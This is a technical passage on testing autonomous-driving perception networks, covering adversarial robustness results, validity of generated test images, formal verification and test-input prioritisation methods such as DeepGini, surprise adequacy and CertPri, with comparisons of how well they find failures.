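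Shifting points harmed detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars. Average precision for this group fell by 85.8% with CenterPoint and by 81.5% with FocalFormer3D. The shifts affected objects within 20 metres about as much as those further away. However, these attacks edit the data after the sensor has recorded it, and someone at the roadside couldn't move thousands of points so precisely.

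The one black-box attack that Chandorkar and colleagues tested reduced average precision by at most 2.6% on nuScenes. They conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but a single unsuccessful attack can't establish that. The result gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a different black-box attack might lower.

For camera networks, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Newer networks score better on ordinary images, but their performance under attack and corruption has improved more slowly. At an attack strength of ε = 8, almost every segmentation network failed completely, so the results were not useful for comparing them. Performance under attack also poorly predicted performance under corruption, so a tester needs to measure both. The main results come from everyday photographs, so rankings on road scenes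 could differ.

Corruptions and attacks can also reinforce each other. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches designed for image classifiers reduced the mAP of YOLOv8, a fast detector, from 36.7 to 33.4, but patches combined with noise reduced it to 15.9. The comparison doesn't include noise alone, which may account for much of the larger drop. A tester should run the clean image, the patch alone, the noise alone and the two together.

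Attack success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers use different confidence thresholds for counting an object as detected. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ignores detections below 0.5 for ordinary detectors, while Chandorkar and colleagues use 0.15. An attack that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.3 therefore counts as a success under the first threshold but not the second. A manufacturer should test with the threshold its car's planner uses. Gupta and Passerone want benchmark reports to state the severity of each corruption, the size of the permitted change, the attacker's access and the number of queries, so that others can tell which results are comparable.

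### How a pool goes wrong

Test generators change an image with a known label and keep its original label. They record a failure when the network's prediction changes. But if the change has turned a 3 into an 8, the original label no longer applies, and the tool records a failure even when the network correctly predicts "8".

Riccio and Tonella measured how often generated tests are invalid in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). They ran five generators on networks that classify handwritten digits, house numbers and ordinary photographs, and asked 220 people to label the resulting images, two per image. A test was valid if both people could assign it to one of the task's classes. It counted as a real failure only if they also chose the original label.

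Most generated images were valid, but many no longer matched their original label. For house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept it. The two worst tools, at 9% each, were DeepJanus, which edits the curves that outline a digit, and Sinvad, which uses a generative model. Sinvad produced 100 house numbers that all counted as failures. People agreed that 67 of them were valid, but only about six of those still showed the original digit. Tools that changed pixels slightly did much better on handwritten digits, and 99% of the valid images from one of them, DLFuzz, kept their label.

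Newer image generators help with complex pictures but don't solve the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with 364 people and added diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. With the larger of two step sizes, a diffusion model produced 73 apparent failures from pictures of pizza, of which 63 were genuine. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, 37 of 87 were genuine, and for house numbers, only 4 of 95. Neither study used road scenes, so these rates may not carry over to driving, but they vary too much between tasks for a tester to assume that most apparent failures will be genuine.

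Automatic checks catch some invalid images. They typically use a second network that has learned to reconstruct the training images, and reject any test that it reconstructs badly. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), such a check rejected every image from one generator. But these checks can be too strict or too lenient. In Riccio and Tonella's study, a similar check accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, although people considered all of them valid. It also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, although people considered only 60% of them valid. Overall, automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time.

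A tester can estimate how many apparent failures are genuine by having two people label a random sample of them. If the network appears to fail on 1,000 generated images, and 60 out of a sample of 100 still clearly match their original label, the pool probably holds about 600 genuine failures. For driving, the labellers also need a rule for objects that nobody could see. An image in which artificial fog completely hides a pedestrian is an unfair test of the camera network, but because the pedestrian is still there, the image belongs in a test of whether the car slows down when its view is blocked.

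Some altered images keep their label but are very unlikely to occur on the road. Riccio and Tonella note that noise added pixel by pixel rarely resembles anything a working camera would record, and they consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary performance. Keeping these tests in a separate part of the pool prevents them from crowding out tests with shadows and glare.

Recorded video brings in near-duplicates. At 24 frames a second, a ten-second clip of one pedestrian contains 240 almost identical images, and a single weakness may produce 200 failures. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with the formula

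n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per clip, and ρ measures how strongly failures in the same clip go together. For 100 clips with ρ = 0.9, the 24,000 frames are worth only about 111 independent ones. Near-duplicates also inflate accuracy if some frames of a clip go into the training data and others into the test set. To avoid this, a tester can assign whole drives to one set or the other and label perhaps one frame per second. The full clip is still useful for checking how long a failure lasts.

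Adversarial images made for one network can be much less effective against another. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked DETR with images made for a related detector, DETR's mAP fell to 12.4, compared with 0.97 under a direct attack. Several older attacks built on other networks left its mAP between 12.7 and 28.6, even though they were allowed to change the images about twice as much. A manufacturer that tests this year's network with last year's adversarial images will therefore probably overestimate the network's robustness, and should generate new images after every update.

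Transferred attacks still belong in the pool when the threat model includes an attacker who can't see the software. A manufacturer whose network contains a publicly available component should add an intermediate case. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can calculate gradients through the image-processing transformer but doesn't know the model's driving planner.

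### Proving robustness instead of searching for failures

Attacks can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist, which formal verification tries to do mathematically. For the four-pixel classifier, if no pixel changes by more than 0.02, the score can fall by at most 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, from 0.2 to 0.06. Because the score stays positive, we know that none of the infinitely many permitted changes can hide the pedestrian, without running the classifier on any of the changed images.

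Neural networks are harder to verify because many of their units switch on or off depending on the input. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, each with its own linear formula. Reluplex, a verifier published in 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each by ruling out most combinations early. Other verifiers calculate a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. This is faster and works on larger networks, but the limits widen from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Detectors such as DETR, which has about 40 million weights, are larger still.

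Proofs and attacks together give lower and upper bounds on a network's robust accuracy. Suppose a verifier proves that a network is robust on 30 of 100 images, and attacks fool it on 45 others. The remaining 25 images are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 55%.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it uses only their outputs. It adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. As Yan and Yin explain, the answer can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

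R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The car would have to run the network on all those copies for each frame.

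The radius is usually small. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker equally changes all of the roughly 150,000 colour values in a 224 × 224 image, the guarantee covers a change of about a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale in each value. A sticker that changes 1,000 values by 0.5 each puts the image at an L2 distance of 15.8 from the original, about fifty times the radius.

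Certified defences against patches cover larger changes in a limited area, but they require assumptions about the size and number of patches. Zheng and colleagues tested one such defence, ObjectSeeker, on a widely used detector attacked with a single patch. Average precision for people was 69%, compared with 32% without a defence and 87% with NutNet, the best uncertified defence. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches. A manufacturer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that covers one kind of attack and better measured performance without a guarantee.

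All these proofs apply to small changes around a particular image. Real fog can raise the brightness of a dark van from 30 to 120 on the 0–255 scale, far beyond an ε of 8, and no small change to a picture of an empty road will put a shopping trolley in it. Even a proof for every image in the pool wouldn't necessarily cover the next frame from the camera. Engineers can instead write a formula for fog and try to prove that the network stays correct at every density up to some limit. That proof would cover only the kind of fog the formula describes, so the tester would still need recordings of real fog to check how closely the formula matches it.

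## Ranking the tests so that failures come first

A ranking method gives each unlabelled input in the candidate pool a score that estimates whether the network is wrong about it, and people then label inputs from the top of the list. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2020), who proposed the widely used method DeepGini, argue that this order makes the best use of the labellers' work even if the money runs out halfway. Some methods base the score on the network's confidence, others on how unusual the input is or how easily the network's answer changes, and each type of score misses certain failures.

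### Scoring an order

Researchers compare ranking methods on datasets whose labels they already have. Their usual measure is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which despite its name normally counts failures. If a pool of n tests holds k failures, and oᵢ is the position of the i-th failure in the order, then

APFD = 1 − Σoᵢ/(kn) + 1/(2n)

With ten tests and failures in positions 1, 2 and 4, APFD is 1 − 7/30 + 1/20 = 0.82. With failures in positions 3, 7 and 9, it is 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.5 that a random order scores on average. The best possible score for n tests with k failures is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.85 in this example. The best score is 0.995 in a pool where the network fails on 1% of inputs and 0.80 where it fails on 40%, so APFD scores from different pools aren't directly comparable.

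APFD can also mislead a tester with a fixed budget, because it covers the whole list. Suppose a pool of 100,000 frames holds 1,000 failures and the tester has the budget to label 1,000 frames. One ranking puts 500 failures in the first 1,000 places and scatters the rest evenly, which gives an APFD of about 0.75. Another puts all the failures in places 1,001 to 2,000, which gives an APFD of about 0.985, but the tester finds none of them. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also reporting a figure for the first 500 tests alone.

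Neither figure shows whether the failures share a cause. *DeepGD* (2023) calls a count of wrong predictions misleading for this reason and compares methods by their fault detection rate instead. A selected set detects a fault if it contains at least one input from that fault's cluster of similar failures. The rate is the number of faults detected divided by the total number of faults, or by the labeling budget if that is smaller. With 20 faults in the pool and a budget of 100 labels, a set with 60 failures from 4 faults scores 20%, while a set with 25 failures from 11 faults scores 55%.

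*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) groups failures more simply, by the pair of predicted and correct labels. This needs no clustering, but if the network labelled both a backlit pedestrian and one half hidden by a van as poles, the two failures would count as the same fault.

### Uncertainty

A network that spreads its probability over several classes is more likely to be wrong than one that puts nearly all of it on a single class. DeepGini measures this spread:

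DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

Here pⱼ is the softmax probability of class j, and the score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from these probabilities would differ. For the classes pedestrian, cyclist and pole, outputs of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) score 0.62, and outputs of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) score about 0.04.

Two simpler scores use less of the output than DeepGini does. One is 1 minus the highest probability. The other is the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, with the smallest gaps ranked first. These scores can rank images differently. If one image produces (0.50, 0.48, 0.02, 0) and another produces (0.46, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18), the margin puts the first image ahead because two classes are almost tied, but DeepGini puts the second ahead, with a score of 0.69 against 0.52. If there are only two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", all three scores give the same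 order.

These scores take almost no extra computation, since the network already produces the probabilities. They work best near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the answer. But they don't depend on which classes are nearly tied, so a near tie between two kinds of lorry ranks as high as one between a pedestrian and a pole. They also put confident errors at the bottom of the list. If the image that produced (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) shows a cyclist, a tester working down a DeepGini list will probably never reach it.

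### Novelty and neuron activity

Surprise adequacy compares an input with the training data, on the assumption that a network is less reliable on inputs unlike those it learned from. The comparison uses the outputs of the neurons in one layer, written a(x), rather than the pixels. The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(xₐ)‖ / ‖a(xₐ) − a(x_b)‖

where xₐ is the closest training example of the class that the network predicts for x, and x_b is the example of any other class that lies closest to xₐ. Suppose the network calls an object a pole. If the nearest pole in the training data is 3 units away, and that pole is 4 units from the nearest example of another class, the score is 0.75. An object 6 units from the same pole would score 1.5 and come earlier in the list. The division is needed because some classes lie much closer together than others.

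Searching the training set for every new input is slow. Kim and colleagues introduced a version for their Hyundai study that uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. An output 3 units above average gives a distance of 3 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.6 if it is 5.

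Ranking by novelty can catch a confident error if the scene is unlike anything in the training data, but it tends to miss errors on ordinary scenes where two classes look alike. It also ranks harmless oddities highly, such as a bus with an unusual advertisement that the network still labels correctly.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where testers check that their tests run every line of code. Because coverage describes a set of tests, a ranking has to build the set one input at a time. Suppose a network has ten neurons. Image A activates neurons 1 to 6, B activates 1 to 5, and C activates 7 to 9. Ranking the images by how many neurons each activates gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by how many neurons each adds to those already covered gives A, C, B, and the first two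 images cover 90% of the neurons.

An image that adds no coverage may still be one the network gets wrong. A few varied images can activate most neurons, after which coverage can't help rank the rest of the pool. *FAST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which coverage had no positive link with finding failures, and sometimes a negative one. However, a method based on neuron activity did best in Zhang and colleagues' steering task.

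### Sensitivity to small changes

If slightly altering an image or the network changes the answer, the answer was probably fragile. PRIMA, a method from 2021, makes altered copies of each image and of the network, called mutants, and records how the outputs change. A second model, trained on labelled examples, uses these records to rank the images. Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023) report in *CertPri* that PRIMA takes more than 100 times as long as confidence-based ranking and needs enough balanced examples to train the second model.

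PRIMA also requires internal access to the network, which a manufacturer may not have if it buys the network from a supplier. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, mutate a substitute network instead. They label a small set of images with the target network's predictions and train the substitute to reproduce those predictions. Then they alter the images in the directions that most affect the substitute's output, keep the altered images on which it disagrees with the target, and train it again. They stop when the two networks agree often enough on a separate set of images, or when agreement stops improving.

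The mutants are copies of the substitute with noise added to their weights, some neuron outputs reversed, or some neurons swapped. An input's mutation score is the share of mutants whose output for it differs from the unmutated substitute's. Rahman and Eisty run ordinary images through 100 mutants to find a normal score, then look for adversarial images that exceed it.

Running every image through every mutant would waste time on clear cases, so they use a sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If z of the first n mutants disagree, the test calculates

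Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ,

which shows how much better a high disagreement rate p₁ explains the results than a low rate p₀. For example, if ordinary images have a mutation score of 10%, the test might compare p₀ = 5% with p₁ = 15%. With both error rates set at 5%, the method selects an image when Λ reaches 19 and discards it when Λ falls to 0.053. Each disagreement multiplies Λ by 3, so an image on which the first three mutants disagree reaches 27 and is in. Each agreement multiplies Λ by only 0.89, so it takes 27 agreements in a row to discard an image. Images that pass the test early go to the top of the list.

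The method discards images on which the mutants agree, along with those still undecided when the mutants run out. It can therefore drop an adversarial image that lies well inside the wrong class. The ranking also depends on how closely the substitute matches the target, and the two may agree on ordinary images but disagree on adversarial ones.

Zheng, Chen and Jin's method, CertPri, measures how much an input would have to change for the network to become clearly more confident in the answer it already gives. When they grouped 5,000 photographs by confidence, this "movement cost" differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. They attribute this to misclassified images containing a mixture of evidence for several classes, so that a small change is enough to make the network clearly favour one. CertPri therefore ranks inputs with a low movement cost first.

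If the predicted class has probability p, CertPri sets a target probability of p × (1 + ln(1 + p)), up to a maximum of 1. For p = 0.6, the target is about 0.88. If a change of size 1 can raise the probability by at most L, reaching the target takes a change of at least (0.88 − 0.6)/L, or 0.14 when L = 2. CertPri certifies this lower limit, but it estimates the limit statistically, and needing only a small change to reach the target doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. CertPri also works on networks that output a number, such as a distance or a steering angle, which makes it practical for driving, since these networks have no class probabilities to rank by.

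### Errors made with high confidence

Adversarial attacks tend to produce errors that uncertainty-based rankings miss. PGD can keep increasing the loss after the network's answer becomes wrong, until the network is highly confident in the wrong class, which puts the image at the bottom of a DeepGini ranking. Attackers can mislead other rankings too. Zheng, Chen and Jin explain that an image designed to keep neuron activations low will not stand out under methods based on coverage or surprise, and that an attacker who knows which mutations a tester uses can make an image whose wrong label doesn't change under them.

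A tester who generates an attack already knows the correct label, so the problem mainly affects unlabelled recordings, which might include a road sign that somebody has altered. Networks also make confident errors without an attacker. A common correction for overconfidence divides the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. This lowers the confidence, but with two classes it doesn't change the order of the images.

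FAST changes the network's calculation instead. Chen and colleagues found that some internal features contribute little to confident correct answers but a lot to confident errors. They measure each feature's contribution by removing it and recording how the output changes. FAST then switches off the least useful features for the predicted class and recalculates the probabilities. Suppose a network gives "pole" a raw score of 6 and "pedestrian" 3, so its confidence in "pole" is 95%. Switching off features that contribute 2.5 to the pole score lowers confidence to 62% and raises DeepGini from 0.09 to 0.47.

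Three methods from 2026 look for evidence beyond the final output. Liu and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. Late in training, a classifier's features often gather tightly around the average for each class, and the classes spread out at equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. The researchers measure how evenly the classes are spread at each checkpoint, then choose 30 checkpoints that differ as much as possible on this measure, including the final one. For each input they calculate

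TVD(x) = (1 / 2|S|) × Σₘ Σ꜀ |p꜀⁽ᵐ⁾(x) − p꜀⁽ᵀ⁾(x)|,

where S is the set of checkpoints, |S| is their number, m is one checkpoint, c is a class and T is the final network. Suppose the final network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and three earlier checkpoints output (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.40, 0.55, 0.05). The earlier outputs differ from the final one by 0.68, 0.03 and 0.58, and averaging over all four checkpoints gives 0.32. An image that always produced the final output would score 0. DeepGini would treat the two images as identical.

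The final score adds this instability to 1 minus the margin, after putting both on a common scale. *Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (2024) earlier introduced a method that also ranks inputs by how the network's predictions change during training. But instability isn't always a sign of error. Liu and colleagues allow checkpoints from the last 90% of training, so in a run of 100 passes through the data they may use one from pass 11. A difficult image that the network learned to classify correctly by pass 60 can still look unstable.

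*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* combines uncertainty between classes with novelty. Its method, DuFP, takes the features z from the network's second-to-last layer and estimates how densely the training examples of each class surround them:

density(z | c) = η / (V × r꜀(z)ᵈ)

Here η is a small fraction of the class, such as 1%, r꜀(z) is the distance within which that fraction of class c lies, d is the number of features, and V is a constant. Multiplying each class's density by its share of the training data, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives that class's probability.

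With two features and two equally common classes, an image at distance 0.10 from "pole" and 0.11 from "pedestrian" gets a 55% probability of being a pole and 45% of being a pedestrian, so it is ambiguous. A second image, at distances of 0.5 and 1.5, gets 90% for "pole" and doesn't look ambiguous. But the pole examples around it are 25 times sparser than around the first image, so the network had little basis for its answer. DuFP's combined score can move both images up the list, while ranking by either measure alone would miss one of them.

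*CAFD* adds information about what an image shows. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and phrases in the same mathematical space, to find the ten phrases that best match each training image. For each phrase it calculates a concept failure ratio, an estimate of how likely the network is to fail on images with that concept. For example, if a network fails on 60 of 400 training images with umbrellas (15%) but on only 2% of images overall, a new image with an umbrella is worth testing even if the network's confidence is 98%. A simple statistical model combines these ratios with uncertainty and distance scores.

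CAFD saves time by converting the tested network's features into CLIP's space instead of running CLIP on every new image. It ranks the full test set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in about 14 minutes. But if the network's features do not encode the umbrella, the conversion may not recover it. The ratios also depend on the network failing on some of its training images, and a network that has nearly memorised those images seldom fails on them.

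Errors near the centre of a wrong class remain hard to find. *DeepAbstraction* notes that existing rankings pick up many inputs near class boundaries but few near class centres. Suppose every wheelchair user in the training data were wrongly labelled a cyclist. For a new image of a wheelchair user, the late checkpoints would probably agree on "cyclist", and the image's features would lie among those of other examples labelled as cyclists. The training data would show no failures for "wheelchair", because the network's output would match the wrong label. None of the three 2026 methods would be likely to rank such an image highly, so a tester should spend part of the budget on inputs chosen without a ranking.

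### Unusable images and near-duplicates

A frame in which fog hides everything may produce almost equal probabilities for every class, which puts it near the top of a DeepGini list. Labelling it reveals nothing about whether the network can recognise visible objects. Robust Test Selection, which *CAFD* uses for comparison, sorts the pool into suspicious inputs, probably correct ones and noise, and ranks them in that order. It sorts by the network's output probabilities, so a difficult but valid image can end up among the noise.

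Near-duplicate frames usually get similar scores, so they can fill the top of a ranking. *DeepGD* therefore selects a set of images that is both uncertain and diverse. It measures diversity by the volume that the images' feature vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, this measure is sin²θ, which is 1 at right angles, 0.03 at ten degrees and 0 when the vectors are identical. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters promising sets to find a good compromise between uncertainty and diversity. This search is slow on large pools, which is another reason to thin out video clips first.

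### The access each method needs

The choice of method often depends on how much of the network a tester can see.

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| DeepGini, highest probability, margin | Output probabilities |
| Surprise adequacy | Neuron outputs and training data |
| Neuron coverage | Neuron outputs |
| PRIMA | A network that can be altered, and labelled examples |
| Rahman and Eisty's method | Predicted labels for many inputs |
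| CertPri | Gradients, or enough queries to estimate them |
| FAST | Control over internal features, and labelled examples |
| Neural-collapse instability | Saved checkpoints |
| DuFP | Internal features and labelled training data |
| CAFD | Output probabilities, internal features, labelled training data and CLIP |

A manufacturer that trains its own network can use any of the methods in the table, provided it plans before training to save the checkpoints. One that buys a finished camera system may receive only a list of detected objects, which is not enough for most of these methods.

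### Object detectors

Most of these methods assume one prediction per image, but a detector may return forty boxes or none. The simplest adaptation scores each box and combines the scores, and the ranking depends on how they are combined. Suppose a frame has nine confident boxes with a DeepGini score of 0.04 each and one doubtful box with 0.62. The average is 0.10. A frame with forty distant cars, each scoring 0.10, has the same average, but its sum is four times as high. Ranking by the sum therefore favours crowded frames, while ranking by the maximum puts the frame with the doubtful box first.

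If the detector misses one of ten objects completely and is confident about the other nine, every combined uncertainty score for the frame is low. The worst failure in the pool may then rank near the bottom of the list.

*Prioritizing Testing Instances to Enhance the Robustness of Object Detection Systems* (2023) ranks individual detections instead of whole images. Its tool, DeepView, scores classification and localization separately for each detected object. This matters because a detector can classify a car with high confidence but misplace the edges of its box. DeepView ranks only what the detector outputs, so it can't rank objects the detector missed.

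Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty of each box's position. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) combines this estimate with class uncertainty and rejects boxes above a threshold. A stricter threshold removes more false detections but also more real objects, so the method lets users set separate budgets for the two kinds of error. A tester can likewise keep separate lists for possible misses and possible false alarms, since a single list may fill with whichever is more common.

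To find missed objects, a tester needs a second view of the scene, which a lower detection threshold can provide. If the planner ignores boxes below 0.5, a pedestrian with a score of 0.3 is missing from the normal output but appears when the tester lowers the threshold to 0.1. Video can also reveal missed objects. If a detector finds a pedestrian in frames 1 to 10 and again from frame 27, it has probably missed the person for 16 frames. At 24 frames a second, that is two-thirds of a second, which is all the spare time the car travelling at 50 km/h had. Ranking clips by the length of such gaps puts the dangerous ones first. Simulated drives need different scores, because their outcome also depends on how the car responds.

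Testers can also disturb the detector and compare its boxes before and after. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout* (2024) randomly switches off some internal features, matches the new boxes to the old ones and measures their overlap as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels square shifts sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap is 0.82, and a shift of 50 pixels reduces it to 0.33.

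The paper averages this overlap over a whole test set and finds that sets with a higher average tend to have higher detection accuracy. A manufacturer could use the average to compare night-time recordings from two cities before labelling either. Ranking single frames this way would be a further step, and a box that disappears would have to count as an overlap of zero.

All these checks fail when the detector consistently misses an object. If it draws no box around a pedestrian in dark clothing at any threshold, in any frame or after any disturbance, the checks find no disagreement. Another sensor can still reveal the miss, so a frame belongs near the top of the list if LiDAR shows a person-sized object where the camera network has no box.

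The order should also reflect how serious a miss would be. *Query-based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time* (2022) points out that missing a pedestrian close to the car generally deserves more attention than missing a distant car. A tester can multiply the estimated chance of each miss by a weight for its severity. A pedestrian at 15 metres with a 5% chance of being missed and a weight of 100 scores 5, while a distant car with a 40% chance and a weight of 2 scores 0.8. The weights are a judgement, so the tester should set them before seeing the results.

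### Segmentation and LiDAR

A segmentation network outputs probabilities for every pixel, and small objects barely affect the uncertainty averaged over an image. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high fills less than 0.06% of the area. If the pedestrian's pixels have a DeepGini score of 0.62 and all the others 0.02, the average rises only from 0.0200 to 0.0203. The blurred edges of buildings and trees easily add more than that. A tester can instead average over each segment and rank the image by its most uncertain one. But if the network has confidently labelled the pedestrian's pixels as road, the pedestrian has no separate segment to score. Surprise adequacy, which Kim and colleagues adapted to segmentation for their Hyundai study, may still help, because the features of those pixels may differ from those of ordinary road.

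LiDAR adds the problem of sparse data. If a car ten metres away returns 1,000 points, the same car at 60 metres returns roughly 28, since the number falls with the square of the distance. A detector may still be confident that those 28 points are a car but misplace the car's far side by a metre. *Distribution Discrepancy and Feature Heterogeneity for Active 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that general uncertainty methods suit LiDAR poorly because they ignore geometry. In *Test Input Prioritization for 3D Point Clouds* (2024), Li, Dang and colleagues instead train a model on several features of each input to rank a point cloud classifier's likely errors first.

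*Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) relies on the fact that a mirrored street scene is usually still plausible. It runs the detector on the original points and on a mirrored copy, then compares the two sets of boxes. If the detector finds a car in only one of them, at least one result must be wrong, so the scan is ranked higher. This catches some missed objects without labels, a second sensor or access to the network's internals, but it can't catch a car that the detector misses in both versions.

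Labelling every point in a LiDAR scan takes much more work than labelling a small region, so a budget counted in scans can be misleading. *SELECT* (2025) counts individual point labels and compares candidate regions by how much new information each adds per label. A region that adds 10 units of information for 500 labels scores lower than one that adds 6 units for 100. Once the tester has labelled a region, similar regions add less new information, so their scores fall.

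*SELECT* and the mirroring method both come from active learning, which chooses data to improve a network through retraining. The regions most useful for retraining aren't necessarily those where the network fails most often. A tester who uses these scores to find failures should first check, on a small labelled sample, that the network makes more errors on high-scoring scans.

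## How well the ranking methods work

For classifiers, ranking often finds several times as many failures as random selection does with the same number of labels. There is less evidence for driving, because most experiments use handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews. The few that use road images show smaller gains. The best method depends on the purpose.

### Fifteen methods with the same budgets

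Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 13 networks for the digit, film-review, Android-app and steering tasks described earlier. In 13 of the 30 settings, the candidate pool was an ordinary test set. In the other 17, it included changed data, such as corrupted images, adversarial examples, apps from later years or an unusual mix of classes. They used each method to select 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Five of the 15 methods need class probabilities, which a steering network doesn't produce, which leaves 1,640 combinations of method, setting and budget.

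The table gives averages for four of the methods over the 22 classification settings and the eight steering settings. The average budget was 125 labels, so no method could find more than 125 failures. The error is the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy on the chosen inputs and accuracy on the whole pool.

| Method | Failures found, classification | Error in accuracy, classification | Failures found, steering | Error in accuracy, steering |
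|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 73 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| DeepGini | 59 | 36 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 14 | 66 | 20 |
| Random choice | 16 | 2 | 38 | 1.6 |

In classification, distance-based surprise found nearly seven times as many failures as random choice, and DeepGini found nearly four times as many. The gain was largest where failures were rare. For a digit-recognition network that was wrong on only 1.3% of its images, 125 labels revealed one failure on average with random choice, 51 with DeepGini and 60 with surprise. If a network fails on a share r of the pool, even a perfect ranking can find at most 1/r times as many failures as random choice. When half the inputs are failures, for example, no ranking can find more than twice as many.

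Random selection estimated accuracy about as well as statistical theory predicts. If a network is right 87% of the time, labeling 125 randomly chosen inputs should give a typical error of about 2.4 points, and the measured error for one such network was 2.6. Four methods designed to estimate accuracy did worse than random selection in classification. DeepEST, the worst of them, was off by 23 points, probably because it picks so many likely failures. Such a sample needs weighting before it can estimate accuracy.

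Surprise also took more than ten times as long as DeepGini on average. It needed 975 seconds for the seven pools of digit images, which hold 70,000 images in total. At that rate, a million images would take about four hours, and longer with a larger training set to search. That is still little time compared with labelling, but it could matter for a fleet that records millions of frames a day.

### Steering angles

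Zhang and colleagues tested four steering networks on 5,614 recorded road images, then tested one of them on four altered versions of the image set. Neuron coverage, which favours images that activate many neurons, was among the best methods in six of the eight settings. But on one network it found 29 failures, fewer than the 35 found by random choice.

These counts depend on the definition of a failure. A steering network is almost never exactly right, so the researchers counted a failure when the predicted angle missed the recorded one by more than a threshold, and averaged the counts over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. At a threshold of zero, almost every prediction is a failure, whichever method chose the image. Without that threshold, coverage would have found about 60 failures and random choice about 30, which would raise coverage's advantage from a factor of 1.7 to about 2. A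 manufacturer would need to set its own threshold for each speed, since an error of five degrees is far more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

Adversarial images also raise the average number of failures found by coverage. In the pool where half the images were adversarial, 122 of the 125 images selected by coverage were failures. In the other seven settings, coverage found an average of 58 failures, compared with 36 for random selection.

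The same coverage method did worse than random selection in classification. One network misclassified 12% of its film reviews, but fewer than 1% of the reviews the method selected were misclassified. Inputs that activated many neurons must have tended to produce correct answers on that network and errors on most of the steering networks. Testers therefore can't assume that a method that works for one kind of network will work for another.

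### Failures that share a cause

Ranking has a smaller advantage over random choice when Zhang and colleagues count clusters of similar failures, which they use to estimate the number of distinct faults. In classification, ranking by surprise found nearly seven times as many failures as random choice, but less than four times as many clusters (about 10 compared with about 3). In steering, ranking by coverage found failures in 12 clusters and random choice in 7.5.

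In some pools, a method that found more failures found fewer faults, counted as clusters of failures. When half the digits were adversarial, all 125 inputs chosen by surprise ranking were failures, but they fell into only about 7 clusters. Random choice found only 61 failures, in 11 clusters. DeepGini covered more clusters than either, with 118 failures in more than 16 clusters. The pattern was similar for ordinary film reviews, where surprise ranking found about 120 failures in 2 clusters and random choice found 20 failures in 3.

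On reviews, a method called DAT finds failures in many clusters. It selects uncertain inputs from the familiar part of the pool and random inputs from the unfamiliar part. With budgets of 500 to 1,000 labels on one review network, DAT found an average of 193 failures in 17 clusters, while ranking by surprise found 610 failures in fewer than 3. DAT's failures would probably be more useful to a repair team because they are more varied.

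Small differences in these cluster counts mean little. For one network that detects malicious apps, the published results list an average of five clusters for a method that found no failures, which is impossible.

### Choosing images for retraining

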